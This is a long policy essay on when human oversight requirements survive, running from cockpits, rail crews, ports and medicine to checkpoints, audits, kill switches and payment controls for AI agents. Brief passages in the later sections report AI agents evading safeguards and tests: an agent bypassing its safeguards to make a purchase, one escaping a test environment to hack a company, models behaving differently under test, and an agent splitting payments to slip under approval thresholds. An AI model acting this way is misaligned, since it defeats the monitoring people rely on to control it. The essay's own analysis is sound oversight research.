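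The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in February 2025, as Bauer notes, but EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive. It makes companies disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These changes should help most when injured people know that a product harmed them, but someone wrongly rejected by a hiring system may never find out.

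Insurers have an ambiguous effect on human oversight. Some introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company without cover bears its own losses, which gives it a reason to keep a competent person involved. But Bauer points out that losing cover can also make it harder for a careful company to prove that its human oversight is real.

One way for a firm to prove that it maintains human oversight is to promise compensation if the work fails. Suppose a job is worth €100,000 to the client, who could prove a failure only half the time. The client then needs a promise of at least €200,000 to make up for the failures it can't prove. A small firm with €150,000 and no insurance can't credibly promise that much. Courts may also refuse to enforce the promise because it exceeds the actual loss. Bauer's model suggests that if insurers withdraw for long enough, courts could settle into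 treating such promises as mere compensation, and might not change back when cover returns. This is speculative, since Bauer knows of no court that has recognised maintaining human oversight as an interest worth protecting in this way.

Customers' trust can protect human checks without courts. In the two-company game, 30 of the careful company's 50 customers leave to save a dollar. If customers knew which company used a doctor and valued the check at more than a dollar, they would move to the careful company instead. At a price of $9, a company that dropped the check would earn less than the $100 it makes by keeping it once it had fewer than 14 of the 100 customers. Trust therefore protects checks that customers can see and judge. A patient may notice that no doctor is involved, but someone who buys a chair doesn't know whether a person inspected the machine that made it.

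Professional bodies often know more than customers and are better organised. Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend its AI prescription pilot, and European doctors' and hospital associations helped resist Parliament's plan for medical devices. Their expertise deserves attention, but they also have financial interests. Licensed doctors may earn more if the law reserves work for them, and the testing bodies that signed the European letter sell some of the assessments that AI rules can require. These interests mean that an organised profession may defend a useless checkpoint as firmly as a useful one, though its safety arguments can still be right.

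Voters seem to respond most to harms they can picture. The law that postponed Europe's oversight duties also banned AI systems that create fake nude images of real people. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, a year before the earliest of the postponed duties. McNamara said he was proud that Parliament had fought for it. Hiring and dismissal are also easy to picture, and several US states have considered rules on the use of AI in those decisions.

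These defenders are strongest in work such as medicine, where the service is mostly local, the victims are identifiable and the profession is organised. They are much weaker when one company sells to another. A machine maker's customers want low prices and quick delivery, foreign suppliers are ready to take their orders, and few voters have thought about who approves machine tool designs.

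## Which human requirements have lasted, and which have been removed?

Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) sets out a theory of when workers can keep their place in production even though customers would rather pay less for their work. In his example, plasterers who demand much higher wages are likely to get them if builders have no good substitute for plaster, if people keep buying houses at a slightly higher price, and if plastering is a small part of the cost of a house.

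John Hicks qualified the last condition in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). Suppose builders can buy everything else at a steady price. If plasterers' wages rise by 1%, builders use about λ% less plastering, where

λ = (1 − *s*)σ + *s*η.

Here *s* is plastering's share of the cost of a house, σ is the elasticity of substitution between plastering and other inputs, and η is the percentage fall in house sales when prices rise by 1%.

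A smaller share reduces λ only if η is larger than σ, that is, if customers can do without the product more easily than firms can do without the worker. If σ is 0.2 and η is 1.5, a 10% wage rise reduces the plasterers' work by about 3% when their share is 5%, and by about 6% when it is 30%. If the two elasticities are swapped, the losses are 14% and 11%, so the plasterers would be better off with the larger share.

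A mandated human checkpoint sets σ to zero as long as firms obey it, so λ = *s*η. With a share of 5% and an η of 1.5, a 10% wage rise reduces the required work by less than 1%. But firms can also seek a waiver, lobby for repeal, move the work elsewhere or let the check become a formality. Where those routes are easy, Hicks's qualification suggests that a small share won't protect the checkpoint, though this is an inference because Marshall and Hicks wrote about wages, not the survival of laws. The share also grows as machines make everything else cheaper.

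Six cases provide a rough test of these ideas. All six are well documented because people fought over them in public, and a requirement that everyone dropped without dispute would be hard to find. The cases can show that an explanation fails somewhere, but they can't establish a general law.

### Airline cockpits

Large airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems from a separate panel. From 1948 US regulators required one on heavy four-engined aircraft. In the 1960s they began to judge each design by the crew's workload instead, and approved the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 for two pilots. The pilots' union still wanted three people in the cockpit, and some airlines flew the 737 that way for years.

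President Reagan appointed a task force in 1981 to settle whether new jets needed a third crew member. It reviewed accident records and cockpit workload, and concluded that two pilots could safely fly the next generation of jets and that safety did not justify adding a third person. The union had agreed beforehand to accept the result. Boeing then converted 767s it had already built with a flight engineer's station to two-pilot cockpits. Flight engineers on older jets kept their jobs until airlines retired the aircraft, so the occupation took decades to disappear.

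The rule that airliners need two pilots has lasted. The bank UBS estimated in 2018 that flying with one could save airlines about $15 billion a year, or roughly 2% of their revenue at the time. Many other industries use business travel and air freight, but few spend much on them. An airline can't escape the rule by registering its aircraft elsewhere, because other countries also require two pilots on large passenger jets.

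EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, has studied two ways of relaxing the two-pilot requirement. Under the milder option, one pilot flies the cruise while the other rests. Under the other, a single pilot flies the whole trip. EASA commissioned the work because aircraft technology was improving and the industry wanted to know whether smaller crews were feasible. Dutch and German aerospace researchers assessed the risks (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, 2025). They found that, with current cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (quoted in AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025).

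EASA ruled out single-pilot airline operations mainly because a lone pilot could fall ill, tire or become drowsy, and would have no colleague to check each action (AFM.aero, *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, 2025). It had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). Pilots' unions campaigned hard against reduced crews, and *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (AFM.aero, 2025) attributes the pause partly to their opposition. EASA's stated reasons were technical, and a cockpit that could detect and handle an incapacitated pilot would reopen the question.

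The standard of proof also makes the second pilot hard to remove. If airliners now have one fatal accident in every 5 million flights, a one-pilot airline would need about 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. No trial could be that large. The 1981 task force had an easier job because two-pilot jets had already been carrying passengers for about 15 years.

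### Freight trains

American railways have cut train crews before. Steam locomotives needed a fireman to tend the boiler, and union agreements kept firemen on diesel locomotives, which have no boiler fire. In 1963 Congress imposed arbitration to prevent a national strike, and the arbitrators let railways phase out most of those jobs on freight trains. Later agreements cut crews further, until most freight trains had only an engineer, who drives, and a conductor.

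Those were mostly private agreements. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) made two people the federal minimum for a train crew, except in certain one-person operations identified in the rule. A railway that wins approval for a new one-person operation must report on its safety every year. The rule added little cost at first because union contracts already required two people on most large railways' trains. It mainly stops railways from negotiating the second job away.

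By a rough calculation, that job costs about 2% of revenue. Suppose a train carries 4,000 tons at 25 miles an hour and earns 4.5 cents per ton-mile, or $4,500 an hour. A conductor who costs $80 per hour of running then costs 1.8% of that revenue. Farms, power stations, chemical plants and carmakers all depend on rail freight. Some can switch to lorries, and driverless lorries would make switching more attractive.

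The government and the railways disagree about whether a second crew member makes trains safer. Pete Buttigieg, then transport secretary, appealed to "common sense" and pointed to trains more than three miles long. The railways' trade association replied that evidence linking crew size to safety was lacking, and noted that the same regulator had dropped a similar rule in 2019, according to Trains.com's *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews*.

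In the worst recent accident, an oil train with a one-person crew ran away while unattended in 2013 and killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Canada's safety investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented it, but Canada later required two people on trains carrying large amounts of dangerous goods. In 2023 a train carrying chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, which strengthened the political case for a minimum crew even though the train had three crew members on board.

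Railways immediately challenged the American rule in court (Stephens, *News Wire top stories of 2024, No. 9*, 2024). The rule was still in the federal code in mid-August 2026 (eCFR, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, 2024), and small railways are trying to use its exceptions. In April 2026 the regulator invited comments on a request from First Coast Railroad to run trains with one person (PRIA, *One-Person Train Crews*, 2026). If enough railways get such permission, their annual safety reports could become the kind of evidence that led to flight engineers losing their jobs.

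### Container ports

The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, has a contract with their employers that keeps people on the cranes. No statute requires this at American ports, but the contract works much like a law because it covers every major container port on those coasts. The current contract bans fully automated equipment. Employers may introduce technology that still involves people, but they have to protect jobs when they do.

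Dockworkers' wages are a small part of what customers pay. If moving a container through a terminal costs $400 and the container holds $50,000 of goods, handling is 0.8% of their value, and wages are only part of that. Yet shops, factories and farms can't do business without the ports. About 45,000 dockworkers went on strike in October 2024, and within three days the employers had offered a pay rise of about 62% over six years. The two sides didn't settle their dispute over automation until January 2025. President-elect Donald Trump publicly took the union's side, arguing that the savings weren't worth the harm to workers. The contract runs until September 2030.

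Shippers can avoid these ports by sending cargo through the west coast, Canada or Mexico, but only slowly and at extra cost. The west coast dockworkers' union instead accepted new cargo-handling methods in 1960, in return for a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages. Its 2008 contract let employers automate, and Los Angeles and Long Beach now have highly automated terminals.

The ban may also survive because employers have limited gains to make from automation. In 2021 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. McKinsey, a consultancy, had reported in 2018 that automation cut ports' operating costs by 15–35% but also cut productivity by 7–15%. These mixed results give employers less reason to endure a long strike over automation. If robots improve by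 the time the contract expires, employers would have more to gain from ending the ban.

### Prescriptions and scans

Doctors help decide what counts as safe in medicine, and they would lose work if the requirement for a doctor were removed, but Utah kept its waiver for Doctronic over its medical board's objections. Doctronic's fees suggest that the doctor accounts for most of the price of a prescription renewal. Few industries buy prescriptions as an input, and patients can't legally avoid the requirement unless the state relaxes it.

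After seven months, the waiver had not yet removed the doctor. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would go further by letting an AI system count as a prescriber if the state had authorised it and the federal drug regulator had cleared it. California has moved the other way. A new state law protects clinicians' right to use their own judgement when AI tools are used in a patient's care, according to the governor's office in *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

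Doctors who read medical images have lost exclusive control of only a few tasks. The doctor's reading accounts for roughly a third of what Medicare, the US health programme for older people, pays for a simple chest X-ray. Regulators have cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology, nearly all to assist a doctor. An early exception was a system that looks for eye damage in people with diabetes. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected about 87% of those with the eye disease, and in 2018 the US regulator let it give a result without a specialist looking at the picture. The system works in ordinary doctors' surgeries, where many patients would otherwise have had no eye examination, so it took little work away from anyone.

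Breast screening in Europe usually requires two readers, under professional guidelines rather than by statute. In a Swedish trial of 80,000 women, software decided whether each scan needed one radiologist or two. Results published in 2023 showed 44% fewer readings and slightly more cancers found, at 6.1 per 1,000 women compared with 5.1 under ordinary double reading. As in the cockpit, the good evidence concerns removing the extra person, and it doesn't show that a screening programme could do without radiologists altogether.

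### Hiring and dismissal

The other requirements began when people had to do the work anyway, but in employment, American states are adding people to a process that software can already run. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its warehouse system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over productivity, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), though Amazon said supervisors could override it. One Baltimore warehouse dismissed roughly 300 of its approximately 2,500 full-time staff for inefficiency over about a year.

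California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and employers must comply from 1 July 2027. They may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. The employer may not use output that the person can't corroborate. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the worker must also receive a notice that names someone to contact.

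A review that takes an hour of a manager's time might cost $60, which is little next to a year's wages. The penalty for skipping it is also small, at $500 per violation. On those figures alone, an employer saves money on average by skipping the review unless the chance of getting caught is above 12%. The state can also order an employer to reinstate the worker, which raises the risk, but workers can't sue under the law themselves.

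The state's union federation sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and penalties (Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026)). The governor had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, objecting that it required notices even for harmless tools. The sponsors then dropped the duty to warn workers in advance. Union contracts can waive the law if they meet certain conditions on pay and protection from AI, so unions can offer a waiver in negotiations. Employers can avoid the corroboration duty by arguing that they didn't rely *primarily* on the software.

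Colorado's law covers more decisions but requires fewer reviews. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. If software materially influenced an adverse decision, the person affected may ask for "meaningful human review", which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, authority to overturn the decision and access to the primary evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output.

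Reviewing decisions only on request costs far less than approving every one. Suppose an employer rejects 1,000 applicants, 2% ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour at $60 an hour. The reviews would cost $600, or 60 cents per rejected applicant. A six-minute check of each of the 1,000 rejections would cost $6,000. Nobody has a reliable figure for the real cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what compliance would cost businesses. He asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations.

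On 19 November the state's attorney general adopted rules, still not final in early December, that make it hard for an employer to escape the law by pointing to a recruiter's cursory review. If a decision-maker saw an AI score or ranking, the state presumes that it influenced the decision. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence that the person had enough time, expertise and authority, and independently examined substantial other information. Past decisions that went against the software also count as evidence. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, notes that many hiring teams have never kept such records. An employer might respond by staging a few disagreements with the software, but evidence of a careful review is harder to fake than a signature.

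When a rejected applicant asks for a review, the employer has 45 days to finish it, and AI may not assist the reviewer. That ban preserves the reviewer's independence, but it also prevents better software from speeding up reviews. California's separate privacy rules for automated decisions, which start on the same day as Colorado's law, are less strict. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules don't apply if a person who understands the output reviews it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

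Colorado's requirement could still fail before it takes effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the earlier law, and a federal court suspended enforcement in April 2026. The new law removed the duties on algorithmic discrimination central to that case, according to National Law Review, but Staney reports that the suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation.

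### Petrol pumps in New Jersey

New Jersey has barred drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949. The official reason was fire safety, but established station owners also wanted to stop a cheaper self-service competitor. Hundreds of millions of people now pump their own fuel in the rest of the country, so the safety argument is now weak.

Economists have estimated that bans on self-service petrol add a few cents a gallon, or 1–2% at $3 a gallon. Drivers buy almost as much petrol when it costs slightly more, and few other industries depend on who pumps it. Anyone who dislikes the rule can fill up in Pennsylvania or New York. For decades, New Jersey's low fuel tax kept its petrol cheaper than in those states, so residents had little reason to notice the cost of the attendant.

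Residents are the main defenders of New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol. In a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, 73% said they preferred to have an attendant pump their petrol. A bill to let stations offer both kinds of service failed that year. Attendants aren't a powerful group, and some station owners, who can't find enough of them, have asked the state to allow self-service. Oregon had a similar ban from 1951. It allowed self-service in rural counties first and across the state in August 2023, but still required stations in larger counties to staff some pumps. That left New Jersey as the only state with a general ban.

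### Which explanation fits?

The table compares the cases with the theory's conditions. The cost shares are rough, and the entries on replacement and dependence are judgements.

| Required person | Could firms do without them? | Share of cost | Do many industries depend on the work? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight engineer | Yes, by 1981 | Small | Some | Removed from new aircraft |
| Second airline pilot | Not with current cockpits | About 2% | Some | Kept |
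| Second person on freight trains | Disputed | About 2% | Many | Kept, with exceptions |
| Dockworkers on the east coast | For much of the work | Under 1% of the goods' value | Many | Kept until at least 2030 |
| Doctor renewing prescriptions | For many renewals | Most of the price | Few | Partly waived in Utah |
| Doctor reading scans | For a few screening tasks | About a third | Few | Mostly kept |
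| Reviewer of dismissals and rejections | Yes | Very small | Few | New, not yet in force |
| Petrol attendant | Yes | 1–2% | Few | Kept in New Jersey, mostly removed in Oregon |

Marshall's first condition explains cockpit crew requirements well. Computers could do most of the flight engineer's job by 1981, but nothing can yet replace a second pilot when the first one collapses. The condition poorly explains laws requiring petrol station attendants, since the customer is a nearly perfect substitute for the attendant. In states that never required attendants, they vanished from most stations, as Marshall and Hicks would predict. Their theory describes what firms do when free to choose, and a law that removes that choice can last as long as it has political support.

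Requirements that make up a small share of cost don't always last. The share is small for the second pilot, the conductor and the dockworkers, but it was also small for the flight engineer, whose role was removed. Hicks's qualification explains why a low cost didn't protect the engineer once airlines could easily replace the role. The doctor who renews prescriptions has the largest share and is the only one in the table whose role a state has waived to test AI, though one trial is weak evidence.

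Human requirements at ports and on railways have lasted even though many industries depend on both, which suggests that costs to the whole economy do not drive repeal. They have lasted partly because workers who can halt everyone's deliveries have enormous bargaining power. Those who pay are also too scattered to organise, a problem that the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule costs 100 million households $5 a year each and gives 50,000 workers $10,000 each. Both sides have $500 million at stake, but only the workers each have enough at stake to make lobbying worthwhile.

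This power is limited because a strike that threatens the whole economy also gives the government a reason to intervene, as Congress did in 1963. The railway firemen lost. A production network can therefore show what a requirement costs, but not whether it will last.

Safety records matter most when they allow a comparison between working with and without a requirement. Opponents of requiring a flight engineer could point to years of flights without one, and the Swedish researchers could compare two ways of reading the same kind of scan. The two-pilot rule prevents airlines from producing the evidence that might overturn it. Exceptions and trials do produce such evidence, which may explain why both sides fight so hard over small ones, such as a single short railway or a few hundred prescription renewals.

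Public opinion seems decisive only in New Jersey, where drivers meet the petrol attendant in person and like the service. It probably also helps preserve the requirement for two pilots, since many passengers would refuse to board a plane with only one. Few people have a view on how many workers a container crane needs, and the union keeps that requirement in place.

None of these cases comes from machine-making or construction, where capable robots would make human requirements most expensive. Professional services, which rank highest today, are only starting to provide a case. California's September package also bars lawyers from handing core work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. Lawyers are well organised, and work for California's courts can't easily leave the state. Much of their other work for companies can leave, so the ban may hold up much better in litigation than in business advice.

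## Can oversight be placed where it is least contested and still do its job?

New Jersey's petrol attendants cost drivers very little, but they now prevent very little harm. A legislator who required people only where the cost was low could end up with many rules like that one. Choosing well takes a second measure, the harm a checkpoint prevents, which is roughly

*H* × *p* × *c* × *r*.

Here *H* is the harm expected without the checkpoint, *p* is the share of it that passes through the checkpoint, *c* is the chance the person there recognises a problem, and *r* is the share of the recognised harm the person can still avert. Suppose faulty payments would do $100 million of harm a year without review. If 80% of that harm passes through a review, and reviewers recognise 60% of it and can still avert 90% of what they recognise, the review prevents about $43 million. If half of those payments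 moved to a route without reviewers, it would prevent about $22 million.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the harm from losing control of AI systems, so the placements in this table are judgements.

| | Prevents little harm | Prevents much harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | A petrol attendant; a manager's glance at each dismissal | A commander's consent to a lethal strike; a short review of each new AI model, while models take months to develop |
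| Costly | A signature after every step on a reliable production line | People doing a fixed share of AI research; a person's approval of each new robot factory, once robots can build them |

Cheap checkpoints often control little because cost and control both depend partly on how many industries rely on the work being checked. When many industries depend on a machine maker, slowing it down is expensive, but a person who can refuse to approve its machines can influence all those industries, while someone who can refuse to serve a restaurant meal controls only that meal.

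A checkpoint can still cost little and give people a lot of control. Its cost depends on what it delays in ordinary times, while the control it gives depends on what the person there could withhold. An engineer who can disconnect a data centre, for example, costs one salary in a year when nothing goes wrong, but could halt everything that runs there. Cost also rises with the number of items to approve, because more approvals take more people. The most promising places for a person are therefore decisions that are few and have large consequences.

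### A million decisions and 10,000 reviews

Suppose a company's software makes a million decisions a year, and its staff have time to review 10,000 of them properly. Of the million, 5,000 are irreversible.

| Rule | Reviews used | Output | What the reviewers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every item | 10,000 | Falls by 99% | Everything that goes out |
| Audit a random 1% | 10,000 | Unchanged | A fault repeated 100 times, with a probability of 63% |
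| Approve irreversible actions only | 5,000 | Unchanged | Every irreversible action |
| Approve irreversible actions and audit 5,000 others | 10,000 | Unchanged | Every irreversible action, and a fault repeated 100 times among the rest, with a probability of 40% |

When an audit samples 1% of decisions at random, each faulty decision has a 99% chance of escaping it. A fault that happens 100 times therefore has a 63% chance of being sampled at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If reviewers recognise only 60% of the faults they look at, the chance of catching it drops to 45%. A fault that happens once has only a 1% chance of being sampled, while one that happens 500 times is almost certain to be. An audit also finds faults after they have done some damage. When a fault keeps recurring, the first case to reach a reviewer is on average the hundredth.

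Approving the irreversible actions beforehand avoids that damage, but something has to pick them out of the million. If software does this and misses 2% of them, 100 irreversible actions go ahead without review. False alarms are a bigger practical problem. If the software wrongly flags 1% of the reversible decisions, reviewers get 9,950 extra items and no longer have time for them all. They can keep up only if the false-alarm rate is about 0.5% or less.

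Real AI agents seem to take irreversible actions at a similar rate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions that agents took through the company's public interface, and Anthropic's model Claude classified 0.8% of them as irreversible. That is about 8,000 actions, which 10,000 reviews would cover. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. Claude also classified each action in isolation, so it could have missed harm that builds up over many reversible steps. And if agents took ten times as many actions, about 80,000 would be irreversible, eight times what the reviewers could handle.

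Irreversible actions aren't always important, either. Anthropic's example of one is an email to a customer. A sensible rule would also consider how much damage an action could do, and financial regulators are moving that way. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets international standards for financial regulation, had drafted guidance calling for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the final version asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

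### Where factories put their inspectors

Engineers have studied a version of this problem since the 1960s, which is where to inspect parts along a production line. Suppose a part goes through three stages. The first two each ruin 5% of parts, the second costs $10, and the third costs $100. An inspection costs $2 and always finds a ruined part. Inspecting between the first two stages would save 5% of $10, or 50 cents per part on average, so it isn't worth doing. By the third stage, 9.75% of parts are ruined, so an inspection saves $9.75 on average. The factory should inspect once, just before the third stage. The same reasoning favours a human check just before an irreversible action, with the harm taking the place of the $100.

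Lindsay and Bishop's *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964), an early paper on the problem, assumed perfect inspectors and costs that rise in proportion to the number of items. Under those assumptions, the best plan at any stage is to inspect either everything or nothing, because if inspecting one item saves more than it costs, so does inspecting the next. White (1967), in *Shortest route models for the allocation of inspection effort*, treated choosing which stages to inspect as a route-finding problem. This works because a perfect inspection removes every earlier fault, so the planner can work out the cost of each stretch between two possible inspections and pick the cheapest chain of stretches.

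An all-or-nothing rule for inspection need not rule out a 1% audit, because inspections and audits have different purposes. Inspectors on the line remove bad items, and each inspection is worth about as much as the last. Auditors look for a fault in the process, so once they have found it, further examples are worth much less.

Inspectors also make mistakes. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, allowed for this and found that the best policy at each stage usually has one region where the factory should inspect and one where it shouldn't. They also showed that this pattern can fail, so a rule such as "check whenever the risk is above 5%" is a good starting point but may not be the cheapest policy. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, from 1982, distinguished inspectors whose error rates are known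 and constant from erratic ones, whose performance varies at random. People who review AI output look more like the erratic kind. In the experiment described earlier, how often physicians resisted a wrong answer depended heavily on whether the answer seemed to have a source.

These models assume that faults occur independently of where inspectors look. But a company can redesign its process to avoid a review, and an AI agent pursuing a goal may find a path that no one is watching. Inspection theory is therefore a better guide to honest mistakes than to evasion.

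### Approving a system instead of each output

Several financial regulators doubt that people can approve each action an AI agent takes. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that having a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026). The Financial Stability Board's June consultation report called real-time human monitoring impractical as the use of agents grows, because an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at both institutions thought it more important to retain overall accountability.

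Banks and insurers have told the Bank of England much the same. At meetings in late 2025, several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems as a whole may do, according to the Bank's summary (2026). They would save money if regulators agreed, so their view is weaker evidence than the officials'. The officials haven't abandoned human approval. In its October guidance, the FSB strengthened human oversight of riskier uses and dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", warning that agents "do not reason like humans".

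One alternative is to approve the system once instead of reviewing each decision. If experts spend 400 hours on the approval at $100 an hour, and the system makes a million decisions a year, the approval costs 4 cents per decision over one year. Having the same experts spend six minutes reviewing each decision would cost $10 per decision.

The obvious weakness is that the system may change after approval. The FSB notes that suppliers may replace the model behind a product without adequate notice. If approval is annual and a harmful change happens at a random time, the changed system will run for six months on average before the next review and make 500,000 decisions. Running a fixed set of test cases every week would cut that to about 10,000, provided the tests detect the fault. They may miss it because, as Breeden points out, some models behave differently in tests than in use.

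A law could instead make the approval lapse whenever the model changes. That would close the gap, but it could delay security fixes, which Breeden says financial firms must install quickly because attackers can study a published fix to learn what it repairs. The law would need a fast route for urgent fixes, with a proper review soon afterwards, but firms would be tempted to describe other changes as urgent.

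### Stopping instead of approving

Programmers who use AI agents tend to approve fewer actions as they gain experience, but they interrupt more often. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. With experience, users also went from interrupting 5% of the agent's stretches of work to interrupting around 9%.

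Anthropic, which sells the agent, interprets this as experienced users actively monitoring the agent instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions is a poor measure of how many mistakes users catch. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder work.

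A programmer can watch one agent, but a trading agent that places 1,000 orders a second places 60,000 in the minute a person might take to read an alarm, so the stop has to be automatic. Breeden suggests exploring circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch in September (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). People would still choose the limits beforehand and decide when trading could resume, which are rare decisions they can make slowly.

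The person who holds the power to stop a system also has to be willing to use it. Suppose stopping a bank's software for two days would cost $2 million, while letting a real fault run would cost $50 million. Stopping is worthwhile only if the chance of a real fault is above 4%. If a backup can handle 90% of the bank's business, a stop costs $200,000, and the threshold falls to 0.4%. To protect against cyberattacks, Breeden raises the idea of completely separate backup systems, or of one institution taking over another's basic functions. The same arrangements would make it easier to switch off a misbehaving AI system. The backup may therefore account for most of the cost of a credible power to stop, and a company will be tempted to cut it after years without using it.

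### Payments, licences and company registers

AI agents that buy things need access to money, and a few institutions control most of that access. Denton (2025), who works on payments at the Bank of England but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that this makes payments a good place to control agents. Payments are easy to measure, and banks and card networks can already see and block them because anti-money-laundering laws require it. Denton's suggestions include registering the accounts that agents control, capping agents' spending, referring unusual activity for closer scrutiny and preparing powers to cut off dangerous agents. People would keep their existing freedom over their own money.

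A limit enforced by an outsider also doesn't depend on the agent complying with it. Denton describes a journalist whose OpenAI agent bypassed its own safeguards and spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking. A bank could have held that payment until the journalist confirmed it.

But much harm involves no payment. In July an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A spending cap would probably not have stopped the attack. Companies that mainly supply one another, as in Binder's industrial core, could also keep banks from seeing most of their trade. If one company sells another $100 million of goods and buys $98 million in return, and they settle only the difference, the bank sees a payment of $2 million, about 1% of the trade.

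Company registers are another possible gateway. The UK's Companies Act 2006 already requires every company to have at least one human director. This costs almost nothing, since the number of directors required doesn't rise with output. But some people lend their names to hundreds of companies and take no part in running them, so their oversight is only nominal. Capping the number of directorships one person can hold would help, as would making directors personally answerable for what their company's software does.

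Licensing mines, power stations and factories may offer more control, because physical expansion is hard to hide. One decision can cover decades of production, so the number of decisions grows with the number of sites rather than with output. Delays could be very expensive if industry were doubling every year, though officials could reduce them by reviewing plans while builders prepare the site. However, a factory licensed for one use may be making something else five years later.

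### Liability instead of presence

The officials who prefer accountability to individual approvals want someone to answer for the whole process. British banks already have to name senior managers responsible for particular areas of the business, which adds no time to individual decisions. Liability applies the same idea to companies.

A customer who can't prove every failure needs a promise larger than the loss, as in the earlier example of the €100,000 job. Bauer argues that shared AI models can raise the amount needed. If the customer's checking software uses the same model as the supplier's, it may miss the same errors. If shared blind spots hid 40% of the failures that a customer could otherwise prove, a promise of about 1.2 times the loss would have to rise to about twice the loss.

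English courts may enforce a payment larger than the loss if it protects a legitimate interest and is in proportion to it. Bauer supposes that maintaining real human backup could count as such an interest, but only where courts can see that large promises really do distinguish firms that have it from firms that don't. The multiple of the loss that people expect courts to enforce, *m*, then depends on itself:

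next *m* = 1 + λ × *F*(*m*).

Here *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a promise of *m* times the loss would be convincing, and λ is the most that courts would add to plain compensation. For England, Bauer sets λ at 3. The expected multiple, *m*, then settles at 1 if it starts below 1.77 and at 4 if it starts above. In the model, if insurers withdraw and firms can back promises of only 1.5 times the value of a job, *m* falls below 1.77 in the third period. After that, it keeps falling to 1 even if insurance cover returns. If cover returns after one period, *m* recovers.

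Bauer set these values from legal sources and earlier work rather than estimating them from court decisions, so the exact threshold deserves little weight. Any lasting damage may also be small, because customers can make human oversight part of what the supplier must deliver under the contract instead of relying on a penalty. Bauer calculates that the loss can't exceed the cost of drafting such terms.

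Liability is much weaker against disasters. Suppose a company with $50 million has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $1 million safety measure would halve that chance. The measure would save society an average of $5 million a year but the company only $25,000, because the company can't lose more than it owns. Compulsory insurance would narrow the difference, but insurers can pay only a limited amount too, and damages are no use if a catastrophe leaves nobody able to collect them.

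### Ways round the gate

Any rule with a threshold encourages people to stay just below it. If payments over $10,000 need a person's approval, an agent can make 100 payments of $9,900 and spend $990,000 without approval. A monthly cap of $50,000 per account would stop it after five payments, but the agent's owner could open more accounts. The cap has to apply to a verified person or company, which is why Denton's proposal begins with registration.

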